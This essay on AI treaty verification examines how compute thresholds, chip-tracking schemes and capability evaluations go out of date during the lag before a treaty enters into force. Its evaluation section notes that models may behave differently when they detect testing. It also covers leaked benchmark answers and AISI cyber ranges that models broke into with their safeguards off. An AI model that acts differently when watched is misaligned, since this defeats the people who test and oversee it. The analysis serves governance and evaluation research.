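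A threshold can count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning breaks the assumption that more training compute means a more capable model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model. A threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

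Training-compute thresholds don't count inference compute, the computing used to run a finished model. A user can let a reasoning model run for longer, or run many copies and keep the best answer, and get better results with no change in the model's training total. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved results on difficult science and mathematics questions by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have. Running a model is also becoming more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked what companies charge to run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and found that efficiency rose about threefold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The same budget therefore buys far more inference than it did when a treaty's text was agreed.

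Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, weakens the link further. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it copied with about 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a developer could copy a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A treaty could require developers to add the large model's compute to the small one's. This rule would be straightforward to enforce when one company owns both models, but much harder when a developer has quietly collected answers from a competitor's model. Distillation mainly helps developers who are behind, because copying an existing model does not in itself lead to new capabilities.

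The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI first previewed its comparable model o1, and had used less training compute. Once such weights are public, users can run the model without training one themselves. The shortest treaty lag in the first section's table is 20 months, five times as long as DeepSeek's delay. Negotiators should therefore expect that models with some of the capabilities they hope to control will be available for download before the treaty enters into force.

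### Supercomputer export limits

The United States has already tried to regulate computing with fixed thresholds, limiting exports of powerful computers from the early 1990s by their millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1994 it raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. From January 1996 civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. The limit for these countries rose to 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later, 27 times the 1996 figure.

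Each increase came after computers on the market had become faster. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to fall under the export controls, so Apple ran a television advertisement that showed it surrounded by tanks. Congress had made the limits slower to change. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to certain countries, and made the president wait six months after reporting to Congress before raising that level. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

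Raising the threshold did not stop buyers from linking many permitted machines into one powerful system. In December 2000 Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, concluded that the controls were ineffective and that MTOPS was an outdated measure. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts high-precision floating-point operations and gives more weight to processors designed for scientific work.

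American officials had to revise the threshold constantly for a decade and then replace the unit it was measured in. They usually coordinated with allies, but they didn't need other countries to ratify the changes. If a treaty signed in 1994 had set a limit of 1,500 MTOPS and entered into force in 2001, the limit would by then have applied to ordinary office computers.

AI developers are already discussing a replacement for FLOP. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies use pretraining loss to set shared limits. Developers would agree not to go below a given loss until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. This would remove the problem of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining, since a model with a lower loss counts as more advanced however little compute it took to train.

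But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) points out. A limit on loss would give companies a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, and they could use the wait for ratification to find better training methods. Loss is also difficult to compare between companies. Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments per word, so each fragment is easier to predict and the loss looks lower (Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's test sample is small and consists of its own private code. A treaty body would need a common sample that no developer had trained on, and would have to keep it secret until ratification was complete. Measuring loss also requires running the model, whereas an inspector can estimate FLOP from electricity and chips.

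### Thresholds in current law and in a draft agreement

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A company may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below this threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of users.

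The Commission can also change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The Act cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Kumar and Manning note that the Commission can raise or lower the threshold.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a test that better algorithms do not affect. No agency may change the compute threshold. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the Act's definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature would have to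 pass them.

The two laws' compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Efficiency gains would reach that factor in 2.1 years if g = 3 and in one year if g = 10.

A draft international agreement that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would set much lower thresholds, banning training above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring runs above 10^22. If g were 3 at that scale, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP at signature would need only 10^22 after 4.2 years, almost exactly as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention took to enter into force after it was signed. Developers could then reach that capability without entering the monitored range. The draft probably has more time than this, because progress seems to be slower at small scale, but the experiments that suggest this stop far below 10^22 FLOP.

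### A first filter that nobody can adjust

Supporters of compute thresholds know that compute is only loosely linked to capability. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use compute only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer attention, and should base further decisions on other evidence, such as capability tests. Such a filter can be imprecise as long as it is inexpensive, works early, and lets few dangerous models through, and regulators can adjust it as they learn.

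For domestic law this is a good defence. If the EU's threshold catches too many harmless models, the Commission can raise it. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the Commission can designate it individually and then lower the threshold. Mistakes in either direction last for months, or perhaps a year or two.

When an unratified treaty fixes the compute threshold in its articles, the defence of that threshold is much stronger against one kind of drift, in which too many models exceed it, than against the other. The excess is mainly a problem of staff and money. If two models exceed 10^26 FLOP when governments agree the text and 81 do when the treaty enters into force, the inspectorate has about forty times as many to examine. It could clear most of them after a brief check, provided the treaty does not attach expensive duties to every model above the threshold.

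Inspectors have no reason to examine models that have slipped below the compute threshold. An interim AI body might recognize this problem but have no power to lower the threshold or designate a model. The treaty would still cover the largest training runs, which is useful because new abilities often appear there first. But it would miss models that use less compute to reproduce the abilities that had persuaded governments to negotiate.

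Negotiators could leave a margin by setting the threshold low. To allow for 4.25 years at g = 3, they would write 9 × 10^23 into the treaty instead of 10^26. At g = 10 they would have to write 5.6 × 10^21, about a fiftieth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Governments might accept the higher number as a trigger for paperwork, but the lower one would cover many harmless models on the first day. Negotiators would have to choose the threshold without knowing either g or the length of the lag.

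A compute threshold, however low, cannot undo training that took place before the treaty entered into force. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that developers will have released about 80 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. A treaty that entered into force then could restrict later training runs, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights of an earlier model could keep using it.

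## How chip-tracking methods go out of date

To check compliance with a compute threshold, inspectors have to know which chips exist and who controls them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) argues that chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI because they are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. A full tracking scheme would have five parts, which go out of date in different ways.

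| Part of the scheme | What it relies on | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a covered chip | Measurable features that separate AI chips from others | Loss of target, as new products do the same work outside the definition |
| Registry of owners | A unique identifier for each chip and honest reports of sales | Loss of target, as unreported chips accumulate |
| Location checks | Signed replies from the chip, up-to-date firmware and nearby servers | Wear, when a maker stops supporting old chips; loss of target, when location no longer shows who uses a chip |
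| Security features in the chip | Hardware that its owner cannot alter | Supersession by safer designs; loss of target once an owner can defeat them |
| Inspection of data centres | Access, and a complete list of sites | Loss of target, as work moves to sites not on the list |

### What counts as an AI chip

The United States has needed a legal definition of an AI chip since October 2022, when it restricted exports of such chips to China. Under the Commerce Department's first rule, a chip needed a licence if it reached a set level of processing performance and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second.

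In October 2023 the department dropped the data-transfer condition. It kept the performance limit and added a lower one for chips with high performance density, meaning performance per square millimetre, because buyers could otherwise have combined many small, efficient chips. It also set stricter limits for chips designed or marketed for data centres than for gaming chips. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, calculated slowly enough to stay under the new limits but had fast memory, which helps in running a trained model. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20 too, and that summer it said it would grant them.

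The first definition lasted twelve months, and the second eighteen, before the government had to go beyond it. Both periods are shorter than the shortest treaty lag in the first section's table. The department could rewrite its own rule, but an interim AI body could do the same only if negotiators had left the definition to a manual.

For simplicity, Scher and Thiergart (2025) adopt the revised American criteria in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but they warn that other hardware may become important. Gaming chips are the obvious candidate. According to Harack and colleagues, the most powerful ones are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover them or require manufacturers to limit their usefulness for AI. Covering them would extend a treaty on large AI developers to hardware in people's homes.

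*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes large-scale computing as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. It avoids a definition based on today's leading chips because consumers may own equally fast ones in a few years, and it leaves policymakers to set and update exact limits. This wording should last longer than a list of products, but like a compute threshold that moves with the largest training run, it would stop covering hardware that had once seemed worrying.

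### How quickly new chips outweigh old ones

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the total stock grows at the same rate and no chips retire, chips sold before a given date hold this share of total computing power t years later:

1 / 2.5^t

| Time since the date | Share in chips sold before it | Share in chips sold after it |
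|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 60% |
| 20 months (lag of the Non-Proliferation Treaty) | 22% | 78% |
| 2 years | 16% | 84% |
| 4 years | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| 4 years 3 months (lag of the Chemical Weapons Convention) | 2.0% | 98.0% |

Chips turn over so quickly that a scheme covering only those existing at signature would miss most of the world's computing power within a year. The same turnover would help a rule about new production. If every new chip had to carry some feature from the date of signature, chips with that feature would hold 84% of computing power after two years, even if nobody ever found or modified an older one.

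Chips change quickly enough to make outdated tracking methods a practical concern. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips largely displaced its H100 and H200 within about a year, and the B300, a Blackwell model, came to account for most of the computing power the company sold.

The calculation assumes that no old chips retire and that sales grow at a constant rate. Retirements would make the old chips' share fall faster, and sales growth may change. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that global capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate the old chips' share would be 30% after one year and 0.9% after four. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, their share would be 44% after two years and 20% after four. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but does not find them statistically significant.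 The first year's figure is the least certain, because the stock grows at the same rate as sales only once sales have grown steadily for some time. The underlying data are also estimates, and they cover only the flagship chips of Amazon, AMD, Google, Huawei and Nvidia. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* describes the method (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

Total computing power can also grow faster than the number of chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google's AI chips (TPUs) shipped rose by about 65%, while their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI. As chips get faster, old ones make up a larger share of the chips an inspector has to count than of the total computing power.

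Even a small share of the chip stock can provide a lot of computing power. By Epoch AI's count, the chips sold up to about the end of 2025 were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. One percent of that, or 150,000 H100s, would perform nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if each chip ran at 10^15 operations a second and was busy 40% of the time. That is well above the highest threshold in current law. New production can reduce the old chips to 2% of the total, but they would be no less useful for training a model in secret, and better algorithms would make them more useful every year.

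### Registries of owners

A registry lists each chip's identifier and current owner. The registry could rely on a secret key inside each chip, but Harack and colleagues point out that if inspectors update it only on rare visits, gluing glitter to the chip and photographing it might be enough. The glitter's random pattern is very hard to copy and does not depend on the maker's software, which is an advantage for a treaty with an unknown start date.

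To stay accurate, a chip registry has to keep up with sales. The American think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that exporters notify the US government whenever a controlled chip leaves the country or changes hands abroad. Without such a rule, a registry begins with a large gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 4% of the world total but roughly a third of China's, so a registry could look nearly complete worldwide and still be badly wrong about one of the two countries that matter most.

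An interim AI body could start by recording new chips as they leave the factory. As these replaced older chips, unrecorded chips would become a smaller share of the total. The body would still need to look for the older chips, for the reason given above. It would also need national governments to cooperate, because companies would have no treaty obligation to report anything before the treaty entered into force.

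### Checking location by signal delay

Several proposals would have chips help prove where they are. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which returns a reply that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that this method does not reveal an exact position or expose the data the chip is processing. GPS would not work, because its signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake.

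The part of the method that relies on the speed of light is as durable as seismology, because that speed does not change. The proof of identity is less durable because it depends on the chip's own security and on firmware that the maker has to keep updating. A maker has little commercial reason to update firmware for a chip it stopped selling years ago.

Location verification needs only a firmware update on current Nvidia chips, not new hardware, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, a policy institute that studies AI, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, is more cautious. It judges that signal-based checks, backed by physical inspections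 to follow up leads, are the best available option, but calls the cost "non-trivial" and says that the shortcomings have received too little attention. The IAPS and CSET assessments are compatible, since inspectors and an independent operator cost much more than the software.

American law may soon require a form of chip tracking. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry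 Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia had not confirmed his account. In mid-November 2026, the act was still under negotiation as part of the annual defence bill, and a final text was expected in December.

Drafts of the Chip Security Act have become more flexible. A version submitted to the House Rules Committee (2025) in August 2025 would have required location verification on exported chips within a year. The committee's March 2026 text keeps the one-year deadline. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that this text lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including signal checks and on-site audits. A June 2026 amendment begins with an assessment of which mechanisms might work.

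The March text also calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". In a national law with a one-year deadline, this wording protects companies from having to invent new techniques. If a treaty tied its standard to the date of signature, inspectors would be limited to the techniques feasible on that date, however long the treaty took to enter into force. Negotiators borrowing from the bill should tie the standard to what is feasible when an inspection takes place.

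A system built for export controls would also be too narrow for a treaty, because it is meant to show only that American chips have not gone somewhere forbidden. An agreement that included China would need to account for chips inside China, including those designed by Huawei, and China would be very unlikely to accept a system run by the Commerce Department or by an operator the department had certified. Armed forces would object to revealing where their chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state could take public responsibility for a chip without giving its exact position, and accept inspections when challenged.

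Even a perfect location check does not show who is using a chip. A company can rent chips in a permitted country and use them over the internet. If more developers did so, the reported locations would remain accurate but would be less useful for working out who was training what.

### How long secure hardware takes

Besides reporting a chip's location, security features could record what the chip has computed, so that a developer could prove how it had trained a model without revealing the model. Some chips already have early versions of these features. But developers of a treaty system would have to make them trustworthy to rival governments, each of which might suspect the other of tampering with the design.

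| Method | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in person | Could start almost immediately | MIRI |
| Separate monitoring devices for data centres | Perhaps as little as several months | Harack and colleagues |
| Secure processor and tamper-proof case fitted around existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, about 1 more to produce and fit | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with stronger security | At least 2 years to develop, over 1 more to dominate the stock | Scher and Thiergart |

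The estimate for counting comes from MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The estimates for added devices differ widely, from "several months" to three years, partly because they cover different devices. Harack and colleagues mean simple, narrow-purpose equipment that ordinary factories could make, for example for use in a data centre's network. Scher and Thiergart describe a sealed case around each chip. But several months still looks optimistic for anything larger than a pilot project. Baker and colleagues note that precise measurements might need a device for every chip, and therefore millions of devices, and that the most thorough network monitoring would require companies to redesign some of their most advanced equipment.

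Harack and colleagues are more cautious about the complete system, rating rules on computing in data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. *can hardware save us from software* reports that start-ups are working on devices for existing servers, but secure-hardware mechanisms are not yet ready to deploy.

A long treaty lag would help here. Suppose work on a secure chip began at signature and took two years, after which a rule required the feature in all new chips. With the Non-Proliferation Treaty's lag of 20 months, no chip would have it at entry into force. With the Chemical Weapons Convention's lag of four and a quarter years, companies would have been selling such chips for two and a quarter years, and by the turnover formula those chips would provide 87% of computing power. If development took three years, the figure would be 68%.

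The main obstacle in this example is legal. An interim AI body could publish the design but could not make Nvidia or Huawei adopt it. National governments would have to pass laws requiring the feature years before the treaty bound them, and each would be reluctant to move first. The Chip Security Act suggests that a government may require the feature for its own reasons, in this case to stop smuggling. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles as an encouraging precedent. Work on the equipment for checking missiles as they left a Soviet factory had started years before the signing.

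With an early start, the oldest secure chips would also be several years old when the treaty enters into force. Flaws in hardware security are often found after a chip goes on sale, and makers usually cannot fix them in chips they have already sold. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, nearly forty times what the test-ban commission budgeted for all its work from 1997 to 2025. No treaty body could pay for that, but it could move the affected chips to closely inspected sites and wait until newer chips had more total computing power, which would take less than a year at the present rate.

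For this reason Baker and colleagues favour adding separate monitoring devices. Engineers can replace a faulty sensor without replacing the chip it monitors, much as technicians in the test-ban network replace a digitizer and keep the seismometer. But the devices are less precise and might miss a small amount of undeclared computing. Such misses become more serious as the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls.

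### Training across several sites and on other chips

Many proposals assume that a large training run takes place in one enormous building, but developers are already moving away from this arrangement. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres, and Scher and Thiergart expect further progress in linking distant sites. A rule that applied only to data centres above a certain size could then miss a run that used several smaller ones. Inspectors could still use the rule to identify every large data centre correctly, but they would learn less from it about who could train which models.

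In a counter-trend, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the leading companies evidently still see an advantage in concentration. But a treaty has to account for governments willing to accept some inefficiency in return for secrecy, and commercial practice is weak evidence of what they would do.

Negotiators can plan from the start for training that is spread over many sites. Baker and colleagues count all chips under one organization's control as a single cluster, wherever they are, and Harack and colleagues assume that training over many sites will work well. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of concentrating on buildings. All three approaches are more intrusive than watching a few dozen giant sites, because they bring in many smaller owners, but they should need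 less revision.

A shift between kinds of chip could cause similar problems. Google's TPU shipments reached the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, and a scheme that relied on features found only in Nvidia's products would have missed them all. Companies are also designing chips mainly for running finished models. A treaty might exempt these chips if they were useless for training, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can guarantee a capable state couldn't train models on them, especially as training methods change. An interim AI body would do better to specify what a feature must achieve and let each chipmaker decide how to build it.

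### What should last longer

Advanced chips come from fewer than 20 factories, according to Scher and Thiergart. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines needed to make them. These factories and machines take years to build, so inspectors stationed at the factories could record new chips whatever the model. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI reports that five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

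Having only a few chipmakers does not guarantee control over who gets the chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, despite American restrictions. The number of makers could also grow during a long treaty lag. Export controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and a treaty that promised inspections at existing factories would add another. Production will probably stay concentrated through a lag of four years, but it would be rash to count on that for fifteen.

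Electricity use is harder to hide than chips. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide (Epoch AI), and the largest sites use around a gigawatt each, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. These sites need power lines, substations and cooling equipment that satellites can see, so looking for them will remain a good way to find the largest projects.

The power needed for a fixed amount of computing, however, falls over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per unit of energy each year. After 4.25 years, the same training run would need about a seventh of the power. If better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the power needed for that capability would fall about 800-fold over the same period. A project that once needed 100 megawatts would then need about 130 kilowatts,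 less than many office buildings use. Inspectors can therefore use power consumption to identify projects at the frontier, but it soon stops helping them find projects that have reached an older danger level.

Physical counting is the chip-tracking method that depends least on technology, because inspectors can count old and new chips alike, whoever made them. They could visit declared data centres, compare serial numbers with a registry, look for signs of tampering and leave cameras behind. Harack and colleagues think such visits would reveal few secrets, because an inspector walking past server racks learns little about the models running on them.

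Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips at each site, since nobody could regularly check them all. Data centres held about 20 million AI chips in July 2026, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Weekly*, a newsletter issue about the chip industry. If 1% of the chips declared at a site are missing, a random check of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. The work therefore grows mainly with the number of sites, which is one more reason to worry about training that uses many small ones.

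The visits also have to be a surprise. Rehman criticizes the Chip Security Act for describing audits only as "periodic", since an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. Negotiators would probably need to settle this in the treaty itself, as the test ban's negotiators did with the size of inspection areas and teams.

Counting chips cannot find an undeclared site. To find one, a treaty would depend on factory records, satellite images, intelligence agencies and people willing to report a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowers useful because large AI projects have involved so many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. They also warn that automation could reduce these numbers. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a secret project in a few years may need far fewer people who could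 expose it.

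## How AI evaluation protocols go out of date

Inspectors can count FLOP or chips to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but someone then has to test what those models can do. An evaluation protocol has four parts. The first is the set of tasks the model attempts, and the second is the scoring rules that define success. The third is the help the model gets, such as software tools, repeated attempts and a computing budget. The fourth is the rules on access and reporting, which specify which version of the model the testers may use, whether its safeguards are on, and who sees the results.

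A model's score can rise because the test was in its training data, and its behaviour can change because it detects that it is being tested. An explosion's seismic signal has neither problem. Even without these problems, models improve until the tasks are too easy.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, in August 2024. Each task comes from a bug that programmers had reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. It succeeds only if its fix passes hidden tests. An earlier version contained many unfair tasks, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

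Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. Engineers audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task's hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

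That makes 82 flawed tasks, about 16% of the test. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, so the best models had little room left to improve their scores legitimately.

The answers had also leaked. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. Each could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only its identification number. The leaks made the flawed tasks more misleading, because a model that has been exposed to the answer can meet requirements that the task doesn't state.

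OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, but over eight months the best score on that test also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken, and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some hidden tests barely checked the requested feature and would accept an incomplete fix, so scoring errors can raise a model's score as well as lower it.

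An interim AI body that adopted the best available programming test in August 2024 would have had to replace it in February 2026, and then replace the new test as well.

### The British cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and instructs models to break into them. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was weakly defended and unmonitored, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy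 to show differences between the best models.

A test result can go out of date even if the model's name stays the same. Claude Mythos Preview failed on the cyber range Cooling Tower. A later version of the model completed that range in three of ten attempts and another range, The Last Ones, in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

AISI next spent five months on Zero Energy, a company network with much stronger security and no planted way in. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run. The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

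| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore does not show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a well-defended company.

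One OpenAI model failed every attempt at the range and a later one succeeded every time, so the success rate gave no warning that the range was about to be solved. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, because the range was new. The head of AISI said the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for a lot longer.

### The budget and the tools

AISI also uses a set of shorter hacking tasks to estimate the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task so that it can compare models over time, but acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot make the estimate, because its longest task would take an expert only 12 hours.

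AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised the limit to 50 million tokens, and the estimate for the best models rose from roughly two hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones from the extra tokens, so progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a protocol had fixed the budget at 2.5 million, evaluators would still be reporting that no model could take over even the small network.

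A fixed token budget hides the most worrying abilities first, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a score may also stop rising only because the protocol limits the time or the number of steps. More tokens do not always help, though. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

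A model's test results also depend on its scaffold, the supporting software that lets it use tools and keeps it working through a task. When Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on a test of command-line work, the model scored 57.5% with one scaffold and 64.7% with another. In a different test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Developers keep improving scaffolds after they release a model, so a model that fails a test when a treaty is signed might pass it by the time the treaty enters into force, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

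### Test lifetimes and treaty lags

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. For each one, they took the gap between the best and the fifth-best model and divided it by the gap's standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might move it. Calling the result R, they defined a saturation index:

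exp(−R²)

The saturation index is close to 1 when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart, and a value of 0.7 or more counted as high. By that standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference between the age groups was not statistically significant. These figures come from a single point in time, so they do not show how old each benchmark was when it became saturated, but many evidently did so within two years.

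Akhtar and colleagues' claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated is rough, because their count of 29 depends heavily on how one estimates chance. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of tasks, so a benchmark with 500 tasks counts as if it had about 22. Anthropic's comparison table from February 2026 lists five models on SWE-bench Verified, with scores from 76.2% to 80.9%. The study's formula gives these scores a high index of 0.86, but counting all 500 tasks would lower it to 0.04. When the researchers counted every task, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed.

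The index measures how well a test separates models from one another, which is slightly different from what a treaty requires. If five models all scored 10% on a test of weapon-making, the test would not separate them, but it might still be good evidence that none of them was dangerous. A treaty test loses its value when dangerous and harmless models can both pass it, or both fail it.

The individual cases give a better idea of speed.

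| Test | Change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | From introduction to OpenAI's advice to stop using it | 18 months |
| AISI's expert-level hacking tasks | From no model solving any to a 73% success rate | About 12 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Best score from 23.3% to 80.3% | 8 months |
| AISI's ranges | From the first completion of the small network to success on the hardest in every completed run | 8 months |

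All four periods are shorter than the 20 months the Non-Proliferation Treaty took to enter into force, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years. These cases are not a random sample, because people write about the tests that fail, and models have improved especially fast at programming and hacking. But hacking is also one of the abilities that governments would most want a treaty to cover.

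### When a test can no longer rule out danger

Companies often test for a dangerous ability indirectly, using tasks much easier than causing the actual harm, so that a model that fails them is clearly safe in that respect. If the model succeeds, the company needs other evidence to determine whether it is dangerous.

In February 2026, Anthropic wanted to rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Low enough test scores would have easily ruled this out, but the model had roughly reached the threshold, as Anthropic acknowledged in the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. The company relied instead on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed the model could do the job.

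METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this evidence inadequate. The lowest answer employees could choose was a chance of less than 50% within three months, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five employees first chose a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four indicated that the model fell short, and one never answered the question directly.

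METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. Inspectors who had to approve a model before its release would not have the evidence from those months.

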